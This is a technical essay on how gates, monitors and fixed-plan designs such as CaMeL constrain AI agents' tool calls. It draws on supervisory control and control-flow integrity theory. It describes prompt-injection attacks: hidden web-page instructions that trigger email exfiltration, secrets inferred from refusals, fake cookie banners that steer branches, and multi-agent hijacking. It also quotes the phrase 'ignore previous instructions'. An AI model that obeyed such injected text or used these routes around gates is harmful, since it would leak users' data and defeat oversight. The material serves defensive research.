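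Spent approvals can also close one of the gaps in the treatment of arguments if each approval is tied to a specific patch. The approval can carry a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the patch that the reviewer read. The gate recomputes the digest at deployment and accepts only an approval that matches. The agent then cannot use approval for one patch to deploy another, and the inequality holds for each patch separately. This check does not catch a backdoor that the reviewer overlooked.

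### Histories the gate cannot tell apart

The results so far assume that the supervisor observes every event. Ramadge and Wonham model a supervisor's limited view with a projection P, which removes unobserved events from a history and may give different events the same label. If P(s) = P(s′), the supervisor cannot tell the histories s and s′ apart, so it must permit the same events after both. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the supervisor as a function of the observed string alone.

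This leads to a second condition on the set K of acceptable runs, called observability:

*If s and s′ are in K, P(s) = P(s′), and an event e is possible after both, then se and s′e are either both in K or both outside it.*

For a nonempty, prefix-closed K, a supervisor with this limited view can restrict the plant's behavior to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable.

Suppose a gate receives tool calls but not the text that led to them. In one run, the user asks the agent to read a web page and email a summary to an outside address, and the agent does so. In another, the user asks the agent only to read the page, but a hidden instruction on the page makes it send the same email. The gate has the same record of both runs: a page fetched, a result returned, and an email proposed. The rule "send only what the user asked for" permits the email in the first run and forbids it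 in the second, so the rule fails the observability condition. A gate with this view cannot enforce the rule exactly, because it must either allow both emails or refuse both.

The rule against sending private data outside the company after reading a stranger's page is more likely to be enforceable. If the gate's record shows which tools return private data and which pages come from strangers, the gate can enforce a cautious version that blocks all email leaving the company once both private data and a stranger's page have entered the context. This version will sometimes block an email the user did ask for.

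A designer can also give the gate more information. For instance, a classifier could read each page and record it as hostile or harmless, and the gate could then treat the two runs differently. But if the classifier records a hostile page as harmless, faithful tracking fails and the theorem no longer applies to that run.

When a supervisor cannot observe every event, there may also be no single least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a folder must not be published after an edit, and a gate can make the folder read-only but cannot detect the agent's edits while it is writable. The gate can keep the folder read-only and allow publication, or leave it writable and block publication. Neither choice permits everything the other does, and permitting both editing and publication would allow the folder to be published after an edit.

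Ramadge and Wonham avoid this problem by requiring a stricter condition, normality, under which the observations alone show whether a run is still acceptable. A largest normal and controllable part of K always exists, but it can be stricter than necessary. In their example, two vehicles travel along a one-way track of four sections and must never be in the same section. One crossing between sections has no detector. The supervisor they compute holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section.

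The gate's decisions can leak information. Gu and Zhu mention that an injected instruction can make the model attempt a protected action, infer a secret from the refusal and send it out through a later permitted call. Cui and colleagues study an intruder who overhears a supervisor's decisions, and show how to compute supervisors that prevent the intruder from ever being certain that the system is in a secret state. This secrecy is an additional requirement, and a gate that is safe in the ordinary sense may not meet it.

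### Several agents with separate gates

When several agents work on the same systems, each may have its own harness and gate. Gates that are each nonblocking alone can still conflict when used together, like the earlier rules on refunds and emails. Suppose two agents each need both a code repository and a database, and only one agent at a time can hold either. To prevent half-finished changes, each gate prevents its agent from releasing either one until its task is done. If only one agent has this gate, the other can always release what it holds, and both tasks can finish. If both agents have it, the first may take the repository while the second takes the database. Neither can then continue, because each needs what the other holds and cannot release.

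If each agent has a separate gate that records only that agent's calls, a gate can also allow an action that another agent's calls have ruled out. Suppose either of two agents may refund a customer, but only one refund is allowed in total. After the second agent issues the refund, the first agent's gate still has an empty record, just as it did when a refund was permitted, so it will allow another one.

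*Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for local controllers to satisfy global constraints of this kind. In the version in Ramadge and Wonham's survey, which covers a prefix-closed K, K must be controllable, and whenever an event has to be refused, at least one supervisor that can refuse it must be able to determine this from its own observations. The refund rule fails this condition because only the first gate can stop the first agent, and that gate lacks the information to determine when it should.

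The designer can restore the condition by allowing only one agent to issue refunds, or by letting the gates share their records. Komenda and Masopust note in *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* that some decentralised problems have no solution unless the supervisors communicate.

Some decentralised problems cannot be solved by any general algorithm. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, asked whether the records of observers who each see part of a run, taken together, always determine if the run was acceptable. An algorithm can decide this for one observer, but Tripakis proved that none can decide it in every case for two or more, and derived a similar result for a problem of decentralised control.

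According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether suitable local supervisors exist if they only have to be safe, but not if they must also be nonblocking, meaning that tasks can finish. The safety-only case is easier because supervisors that refuse every action they can are the strictest possible, so if they are unsafe, all others are too.

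Undecidability means that nobody can build a tool that takes any set of agents, views and rules and always determines whether separate gates can work. A designer can still often settle a particular case by hand, as with the refunds. Putting all the agents behind one gate with a complete record avoids the problem, but every proposal then has to pass through the same queue.

### Size and arguments

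A single gate for many agents becomes impractical because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten two-phase release agents, with sixteen stages each and one shared freeze, would have 2 × 16¹⁰ joint states, or about two trillion. Gu and Zhu's bound on the time needed to compute the supervisor grows with the square of the number of states. Once the supervisor is computed, the gate only has to look up each decision in a table, but nobody could compute or store a table this large.

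One answer is to compute a small supervisor for each rule, as engineers did for the factory with three machines. Ramadge and Wonham show that if each rule is a pure safety rule, meaning a prefix-closed set, the least restrictive supervisor for all the rules permits exactly what the separate least restrictive supervisors all permit. If runs must also be able to finish, the designer has to check that the separate supervisors do not conflict.

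Some limits on groups of agents also take little computation to enforce. Ramadge and Wonham consider a rule that at most k of p components may be in certain states at once. Applied to agents, this rule could allow at most three to have a rollout in progress. If the components are independent, the time needed to find a supervisor grows only polynomially with their number and size, because the method analyses each component separately. The survey also reports that a single event shared between components rules out a polynomial method for the general problem. A freeze that affects all agents at once is such an event.

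Modular methods are less dependable when supervisors can observe only some events. Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* that no algorithm can check two conditions that researchers use to justify modular and hierarchical supervision in this setting. This holds even for systems with only five kinds of event.

Hierarchical supervision reduces the problem by leaving out detail. In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018), an agent must deliver an express parcel to a café without delay. Delays can occur at one junction, and the supervisor cannot prevent them. A coarse plant model contains only routes, and a detailed one contains the roads that make them up. The designer computes a supervisor for the routes and then works out which roads are permitted within each route. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that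 the result is still maximally permissive, provided that the coarse model is accurate about what the supervisor can refuse. If a script copies a database and then deletes it, a coarse model that listed the deletion as a separate, refusable step would not meet this condition.

An action's arguments cause a different problem. Ramadge and Wonham assume a finite set of events, but "send this text to this address" is a different event for every text and address, and the number of possible texts is unlimited. Gu and Zhu keep the set finite by sorting contents into classes, so their net represents an email only as, say, internal or external. The guarantee then depends on correct sorting, which is another part of faithful tracking.

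*On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) extends the theory to infinitely many events. It describes the agent and the rule as programs in ConGolog, a logic-based language in which actions take arguments. A unique maximally permissive supervisor still exists, for the same reason as in the finite case.

In their example, an agent picks objects from an unlimited supply, uses each one any number of times and then discards it. An object can break during use, and the agent must then repair it. The rule is that no object may break more than once. If the supervisor could prevent breakage, the agent could keep using a repaired object. Because breakage is uncontrollable, the supervisor has to block any further use after the first repair, so the agent can only discard the object.

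The set of permitted runs may be infinite and impossible to write down as an ordinary program. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore have the supervisor decide during the run. Before it permits a controllable action, it checks every sequence of uncontrollable actions that could follow, and refuses the action if any sequence would break the rule. They prove that this gives the maximally permissive supervisor, but the proof does not limit how long the check takes. If there are only finitely many objects, the designer can return to the finite theory and avoid this check during the run.

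### Errors in the plant model

All of these methods start from a description of what the plant can do, and the description may be wrong. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) study how wrong the description can be before a given supervisor stops being safe. They add transitions that the designer left out of the plant model and check whether the supervised system still obeys its safety rule.

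Even a small plant model can have a huge number of possible errors. One example from Shih and colleagues has a single machine and a buffer with room for one part. Its plant model has six states, three actions and seven transitions. Errors could add any of 101 other transitions, in 2¹⁰¹ possible combinations. Most make no physical sense, such as a machine delivering parts it never received, so the researchers asked language models to list the plausible errors. They then used an exact algorithm to test the supervisor against every combination of errors on the list.

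GPT-5.2 listed 18 plausible errors for the machine and buffer, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them together. The researchers also applied the method to Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some fatal. They found that its controls tolerated an operator who pressed "enter" repeatedly, but not one who selected the electron beam by mistake and had to choose again. The researchers connect this second error with the real accidents.

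The error lists are the weak part of the method. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 listed 16 errors, and the researchers judged 10 of them feasible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed 168, of which they judged 60 feasible. Only five errors appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible ones. Longer lists are also harder to test, and the algorithm timed out after 24 hours on two of Claude's three lists. Newer models might produce better lists, but a supervisor that tolerates every listed error may not tolerate the ones that are missing.

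One error that the buffer's supervisor could not tolerate was an unloading step that ran but left the part in the buffer. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and lets in another part, and the buffer overflows. In an agent, a tool that reports success without doing its work would cause the same kind of error at a gate. If the gate records an access token as revoked because the call returned "done", it may admit later steps that are safe only if the token has been revoked. A designer who expects such failures can have the harness check the token's status separately and let the gate update its record only after that check.

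## What program security theory says about fixed control flow

Supervisory control takes the plant as it is and limits it from outside. Programmers can instead write the program so that bad sequences of steps cannot occur. A developer gives up this kind of control by letting a model pick the next step. Theories of program structure and program security show what is lost, and some recent agents are designed to restore it.

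### Reading a run from the program text

In a 1968 letter known as "Go To Statement Considered Harmful", Edsger Dijkstra argued against the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump to any other line. He wrote that people are better at grasping fixed relations than at picturing processes that unfold in time, so programmers should keep the match between a program's text and its running process as simple as possible.

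Dijkstra considered what someone would need to write down to record a program's progress. For a plain list of instructions, the current line is enough. If the program calls procedures, the record also needs the line of each call that has not yet returned, and if it has loops, the number of the current iteration. Unrestricted jumps make it hard to find a similar way to record progress. An observer can still count the steps since the start, but can tell little from that count about what the program has achieved.

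In the eight-page example, the coordinates of the program with the "for" loop show its progress. If it is on line 4 in round five, it has summarised four pages and is working on the fifth. The agent loop also has a line and a round, but by round five the model may have fetched five different pages or the same page five times, and someone has to read the context to find out which.

If a harness offers ten tools and the model makes twenty calls, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of calls, even ignoring their arguments. The "for" loop allows one order, while the agent loop's code allows all 10²⁰. A capable model may choose a sensible sequence nearly every time, but a developer can learn this only by testing the model, not by reading the program.

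In the 1990s Wil van der Aalst developed a test for the structure of business workflows. A workflow net is a Petri net with one place where a case starts and one where it ends, and everything else lies on a path between them. The net is sound if it meets three conditions:

- From every state the case can reach, it can still reach the end.
- When the case reaches the end, no marks remain anywhere else.
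- Every step can occur in at least one run.

The first condition resembles nonblocking. The second rules out work that is still in progress when the case closes, and the third rules out steps that can never happen. Van der Aalst proved that a net is sound exactly when it is live and bounded after a step is added from its end back to its start. Live means that every step can always become possible again, and bounded means that no place can collect marks without limit. Algorithms can check both properties before the first case runs.

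The agent loop passes this soundness test trivially. Its net has one place for the model's turn, ten tool steps that each return the mark to that place, and one step that ends the run. The net allows all 10²⁰ sequences. We could learn something about the task from this test only if the net contained the task's structure, but in an agent that structure is in the prompt.

### How control-flow integrity works

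Attackers can bring back the free jump even in a well-structured program. While a function runs, the program keeps the address it will return to in the same memory as its data. If the program copies an input into a space that is too small, the input can overwrite that address, and the processor then jumps to a place the attacker chose. In 2005 Abadi, Budiu, Erlingsson and Ligatti proposed control-flow integrity as a defence. It works as follows:

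1. Before the program runs, an analysis of its code produces a control-flow graph, which lists the legitimate destinations of every jump. Most jumps have a fixed destination, so the analysis matters mainly for jumps that take their destination from memory, such as returns.
2. A tool then rewrites the program. It puts a label at each legitimate destination and a check before each jump of the second kind. If the destination lacks the expected label, the program halts.
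3. The system keeps code and data apart. The program cannot overwrite its own instructions, since an attacker could otherwise delete the checks. The processor also refuses to execute data, since an attacker could otherwise send an input that contains a valid label followed by hostile instructions.

The four researchers proved, for a simplified machine, that the run then stays within the graph even if an attacker can change all the data in memory at any time. The defence doesn't have to detect an attack. But an attacker who changes the data behind an "if" can still choose which of its two legitimate branches runs.

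In a model-run pipeline, nobody can compute a useful control-flow graph in advance. The harness's graph covers only the few lines of the agent loop, and a hijacked run stays within it even if a tool call deletes the wrong database. A useful graph would cover the order of tool calls, but the model generates that order as it samples. A graph that allowed everything the model might have good reason to do would let nearly every tool follow every other.

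A gate can still check each call at run time, but with such a permissive graph it has almost nothing to refuse.

The separation of code and data also fails in language models. Trusted prompts and untrusted text from emails or web pages enter the model as one stream of tokens, which Willison calls the "original sin" of language models. A processor will never run what is stored in memory it has marked as not executable. Developers can label part of a context as data and train the model to respect the label, but nothing guarantees that it will. When Willison wrote about this in April 2025, there was no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely applying them to text in another part.

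### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that watch a program's run step by step and can intervene only by stopping it. He models such a monitor as a security automaton, which changes state with each step and halts the run if its current state has no transition for the next one. Control-flow integrity fits this description, with the current position in the control-flow graph as the state.

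Schneider showed that security automata can enforce only safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. For example, "Send nothing after reading a secret file" is a safety property, but Ray's rule that a confirmation must follow every payment is not, because a missing confirmation may still come later.

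Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied edit automata, which can also suppress a step while the run continues, or insert a step the program did not take. An edit automaton can therefore delay a step. Under Ray's rule, it could withhold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, and then carry out both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the automaton never makes the payment.

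This works for an agent only if the model can continue without the real result of the withheld call. For example, a payment tool may return a reference number that the confirmation must include, and the harness cannot supply that number until it makes the payment. Unlike a supervisor, an edit automaton can also cause events, so a harness that uses one to insert steps takes back some control of the workflow from the model.

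To enforce a safety property, a designer can remove forbidden actions before the run or suppress them during it. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues compared the two methods in *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* (2019), using the example of a server that must never send two answers in a row but sometimes does. Supervisor synthesis removes the second answer from the server's possible behaviour before it runs. A suppression monitor lets the server produce the second answer, then hides it and everything that follows. Aceto and colleagues proved that for every system and every rule in their safety logic, some monitor allows exactly the same visible sequences as synthesis. They therefore call synthesis the static counterpart of suppression.

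The two systems can still behave differently. After the first answer, the monitored server may try to send a second one and then stop permanently, whereas the synthesised server can still close the connection. The proof also assumes that every action is controllable. In the one-phase release agent, a monitor that waited for the forbidden release would act too late, and only the backward calculation shows which earlier call it must refuse.

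### A plan written before the data is read

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that gives agents a fixed program again. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter written in ordinary code runs the program, including its calls to the second model.

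*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a program, slightly simplified here. The user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: " + messages, EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages without showing them to the planner. On the second line, it passes them to the second model, which must return an email address. On the third line, it sends the message to that address.

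Suppose a stranger has posted an instruction in the channel to delete all of the user's files. The planner never receives this instruction. The second model does, and the instruction may affect its output, but it can only return a value for "email". No files can be deleted because the program has no line that deletes them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents as the requirement that a run stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan must also specify which tool calls follow from which results.

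CaMeL thus restores what control-flow integrity needs, except that it produces a new graph for each request. It guarantees that an attacker cannot change the plan, but the plan may still be poor. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their extension of it on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks for testing prompt injection. They ran the tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and 22 tasks failed in both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

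An attacker can also corrupt the data without changing the plan, for instance by posting a false address for Bob. To defend against this, CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. If the policy allows direct messages only to recipients from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses to run the third line. It refuses even when the address is genuine, because a genuine address would come from the same channel as a false one. The user then has to supply Bob's address or approve an exception.

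These refusals make an agent much less useful. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and then with nine attacks per task. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also plans before it reads any data.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
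| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Even with the policies off, almost every attack failed. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would contain. Turning the policies on stopped the few remaining attacks, but the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks as it did without them. The size of this loss is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, though it was similar for both models.

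Randori loses less because its planner can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable in the program before it reads any data. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked it to make a payment as a file instructed, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data comes from cannot prevent this without also blocking the same task when the file is unaltered.

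Two of the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL show a limit of fixed programs. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that went through the instructions, with a branch for each tool. Execution followed this program throughout, but the program could make any tool call that the file's instructions specified. A plan written in advance restricts an attacker only if it is more specific than the agent loop, and some requests are too open-ended for the planner to write such a plan.

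Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program starts with "rich" set to true and, through two linked tests, sets it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes "rich", so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret. But anyone who sees that "rich" is still true can tell that the balance is high, and the program can send an email that depends on that value. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that such leaks cannot occur in the interpreter Randori runs on.

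### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

A planner, like the programmer in the eight-page example, has to foresee every situation in which the task would need a different step. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. Stronger planners anticipate more situations, so this drop will probably keep shrinking.

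The problem is greatest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to write the program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had planners write branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and a typical run used about half of the plan. The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

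Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. The planners they tested, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old, so current models may do better.

Their agents also had a weakness that control-flow integrity does not prevent in ordinary programs. Foerster and colleagues use the term branch steering for attacks that use false data to make the agent take a branch already in the plan. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan says to close any cookie banner, so the model that reads the screen returns the position of the fake one, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both defences.

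*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also concludes that trusted planning does not stop untrusted values from steering a run between authorised branches. It presents a defence, COBRA, that constrains the branches themselves, and one of its tests checks whether permissions expire when the run moves to another branch.

Such designs are partly meant to limit what an agent can do. Willison quotes a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on patterns that constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Giving up generality for security is reasonable for a bank transfer but a poor trade-off for open-ended research.

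### Checking the plan before it runs

A plan written as text can be checked for properties that no monitor could enforce. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT translates a CaMeL plan into a state machine and uses a model checker, which examines every possible path, to test it against a set of rules. Under one rule, a plan that opens an incident ticket must later resolve or escalate it. A security automaton cannot enforce this rule because it can use only the steps already taken. The model checker can test it because the plan already contains every branch the run could take.

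If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces a path on which this happens, and CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner so that it can repair the plan. This all happens before the agent uses any tool. CaMeLoT treats each loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty versions of a plan for handling a security incident. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL with only run-time checks caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test mainly confirms that the two methods cover different things. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. Passing the check shows only that a plan will call the tool that resolves the ticket, and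 that call may still fail.

### Authority for each action

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lets the model keep choosing the next step but checks what authorizes each action. In one example, a coding agent reads an error log that an attacker may have altered. The log is allowed to determine which file the agent opens, once trusted code has confirmed that the path is valid, but not which tool the agent uses, whether a change counts as approved, or whether the agent tries again.

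Before a call runs, the gate requires authority for its protected arguments, for its exact effect, and for making the call. All three must refer to the same action. For a change to a code repository, the authorised effect includes the starting version and the old and new contents of each file, so the agent can't reuse the authorisation elsewhere. The agent can use the permission to make the call only once, like the approvals in Gu and Zhu's net.

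In 400 trials with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without the required authority, and the agents completed the task safely in 231. Of the other 169 trials, 73 failed because the gate could not parse the model's output, 61 because the effect was never authorised, and 35 because the authorised change did not solve the task. The guarantee depends on complete mediation, correct policies and a reliable record of what influenced each argument. The model can still take authorised actions in an order that nobody planned, so the guarantee does not restore a control-flow graph.

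The term "control-flow integrity" can also refer to a much weaker defense. In *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026) rank the parts of a prompt from the system's instructions down to retrieved documents, and search the lower-ranked parts for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They say the original theory inspired their method, but that the method is not "a direct theoretical transfer". Their filter caught all 100 attacks in their own test set and blocked none of the 50 harmless requests. However, an attacker can avoid a list of phrases by using different words, while the original proof holds for any input the attacker sends.

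### Several agents with separate plans

When agents pass work to each other, an attacker can also target the choice of which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) defines control-flow hijacking of a multi-agent system as an attack in which processing an input redirects the system's remaining actions to ones the attacker specified.

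Giving each agent its own CaMeL does not rule this out. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which a parent agent calls other agents as tools. The parent's program can insert a tool result into its message to another agent, whose planner then treats that message as a trusted request from its user. They proved that if agents can pass on results this way, any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data violates control-flow integrity for some request, even if every agent satisfies it separately.

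Their solution sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving planner learns only the names of the data values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, in 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and in none with this change. Older models raise these averages considerably. Without any CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of runs with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks were not adapted to the defences, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt had some success against every frontier model tested.

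## Theory for controllers that choose at random and ask again when refused

The results so far establish whether a bad event can happen, regardless of how the model samples its next step. They don't cover how often it will happen if nothing forbids it, or how many refusals an agent will run into before it finishes, because both depend on how likely the model is to propose each step.

### Supervising a random process

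Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018), in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, assign a probability to every transition of the plant. In each state, the probabilities of the possible events sum to at most one, and the remainder is the chance that nothing further happens. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its events.

Their supervisor may also choose at random, drawing a set of events to permit after each observed history. Deng and colleagues prove that any such supervisor is equivalent to a simpler one, which multiplies the probability of each controllable event by a factor between 0 and 1 and leaves the probabilities of uncontrollable events unchanged.

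In their example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the designer wants it to search the left and right areas in the ratio 5 to 4. No fixed rule achieves this, because permitting both turns keeps the ratio at 1 to 1, permitting only one sends the robot the same way every time, and forbidding both leaves it stuck. A supervisor can achieve the ratio if it always permits the left turn and permits the right turn 80% of the time. The robot then turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.4, and otherwise does nothing.

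Suppose the designer specifies a probability for each event after each history, never higher than the plant's own. A random supervisor can produce exactly these probabilities if and only if two conditions hold:

- Every uncontrollable event keeps the probability it has in the plant.
- If two histories look the same to the supervisor, the specification scales each controllable event by the same factor after both.

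These two conditions are the probabilistic versions of controllability and observability. The robot at first fails the second condition because its supervisor cannot distinguish an obstacle straight ahead from one that also blocks the left side, and the robot must always turn right when the left side is also blocked. The condition holds once the supervisor receives the signal for an obstacle straight ahead.

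In this version of the theory, the probability of a forbidden event becomes a probability that nothing happens. In the earlier version, from Lawford and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic DES* (1993), the permitted events share that probability in proportion to their own probabilities, as Pantelic, Lawford and Postma explain in *A Framework for Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems*. The specification then only has to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of uncontrollable events, and it cannot require a controllable event to occur more often than it would if the supervisor always permitted it.

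Pantelic and colleagues apply this to two sensors that share a processor. Without a supervisor, the first sensor gets the processor 95% of the time when both are waiting. But the second carries obstacle warnings and should get it four times as often as the first. A supervisor that permits the first sensor's access with probability 0.2105 produces this ratio. It also prevents both sensors from using the processor at once.

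A language model that tries again after a refusal behaves like the second version but needs more calls. Suppose a model proposes to delete a file with probability 0.5, read it with probability 0.3 and list the folder with probability 0.2, and a gate refuses the deletion. If the model draws from the same probabilities until the gate allows an action, it will end up reading 60% of the time and listing 40% of the time, as in Lawford and Wonham's theory. It will need two calls on average instead of one, but the theory does not include the number of calls.

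Neither version relaxes safety. Deng and colleagues point out that a designer who only wants a safe and nonblocking system can drop the probabilities and use the ordinary theory. If no supervisor can match the desired probabilities exactly, Pantelic and colleagues compute the maximally permissive safe supervisor, then choose probabilities within it that are as close as possible to the desired ones.

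Other work in this field allows "soft" specifications, which the system may violate within some tolerance. Ray makes the same distinction for agents, between enforcing a specification on every run and bounding the average risk under stated random assumptions. A bound of 1% per run permits about ten violations in a thousand runs, and all ten could affect the same user. The bound also holds only while new runs resemble those the designer had in mind. An attacker who plants text in a web page is trying to change the model's probabilities, so the bound is weakest when people most need it, whereas a worst-case guarantee still holds.

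### What 99% per step implies

People often argue that long agent runs must fail because small errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, steps are independent, and one failure ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for ten steps, 0.61 for fifty and 0.37 for a hundred. An agent would need a success probability of about 0.999 per step to finish a hundred steps nine times out of ten.

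Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that measures a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per human-minute, its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and offered the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

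The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If all we know is that each of a hundred steps fails 1% of the time, the chance of a flawless run could be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 0 if every run contains exactly one failure, and 99% if all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs.

Failures probably cluster within runs. Suppose a model misunderstands its task in one run out of ten, fails 10% of the steps in that run, and makes no errors in the other nine. The average failure rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if failures were independent. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect correlated errors even within a single output. The model processes every token with the same fixed matrices, so its errors are not independent random draws.

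This example also shows why it is hard to measure how the risk changes during a run. At the first step, 1% of all runs fail. By the fiftieth step, nearly all the misunderstood runs have already failed, so the failure rate among the survivors is close to zero, although no run has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this objection to recent analyses that fit the curve

*S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)*

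to success rates, where *S(t)* is the chance of surviving a task of length *t* and *s* sets the time scale. A shape κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a shape below 1 means a falling one. One analysis found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate after all. But tasks of mixed difficulty would produce the same curve even if the failure rate were constant within each task.

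Other measurements also depart from a constant failure rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate would make it only about three times shorter. A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 gives the observed range.

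*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a departure in the opposite direction, with success falling faster than the independent formula allows. In 23,392 episodes with ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest. The paper suggests that this happens because agents persist in an error once they have made it. But the formula already assumes that one error ruins the run, so persistence cannot make the outcome worse. A more likely explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start. With GLM-4.5 Air, the share of episodes that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest.

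Steps also differ in how much they matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate for tokens with two, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

*P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)*

Here *k* of the *n* tokens are key tokens. If five of a hundred choices each have a 1% risk of error and the others have almost none, the output is correct about 95% of the time. The number of choices that can go badly wrong then matters more than the length of the run.

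The assumption that agents never recover is also too pessimistic. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes a hundred steps 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model and found the later one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. The decay formula in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a term for earlier errors, but the term becomes positive only after the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't get back to the right answer.

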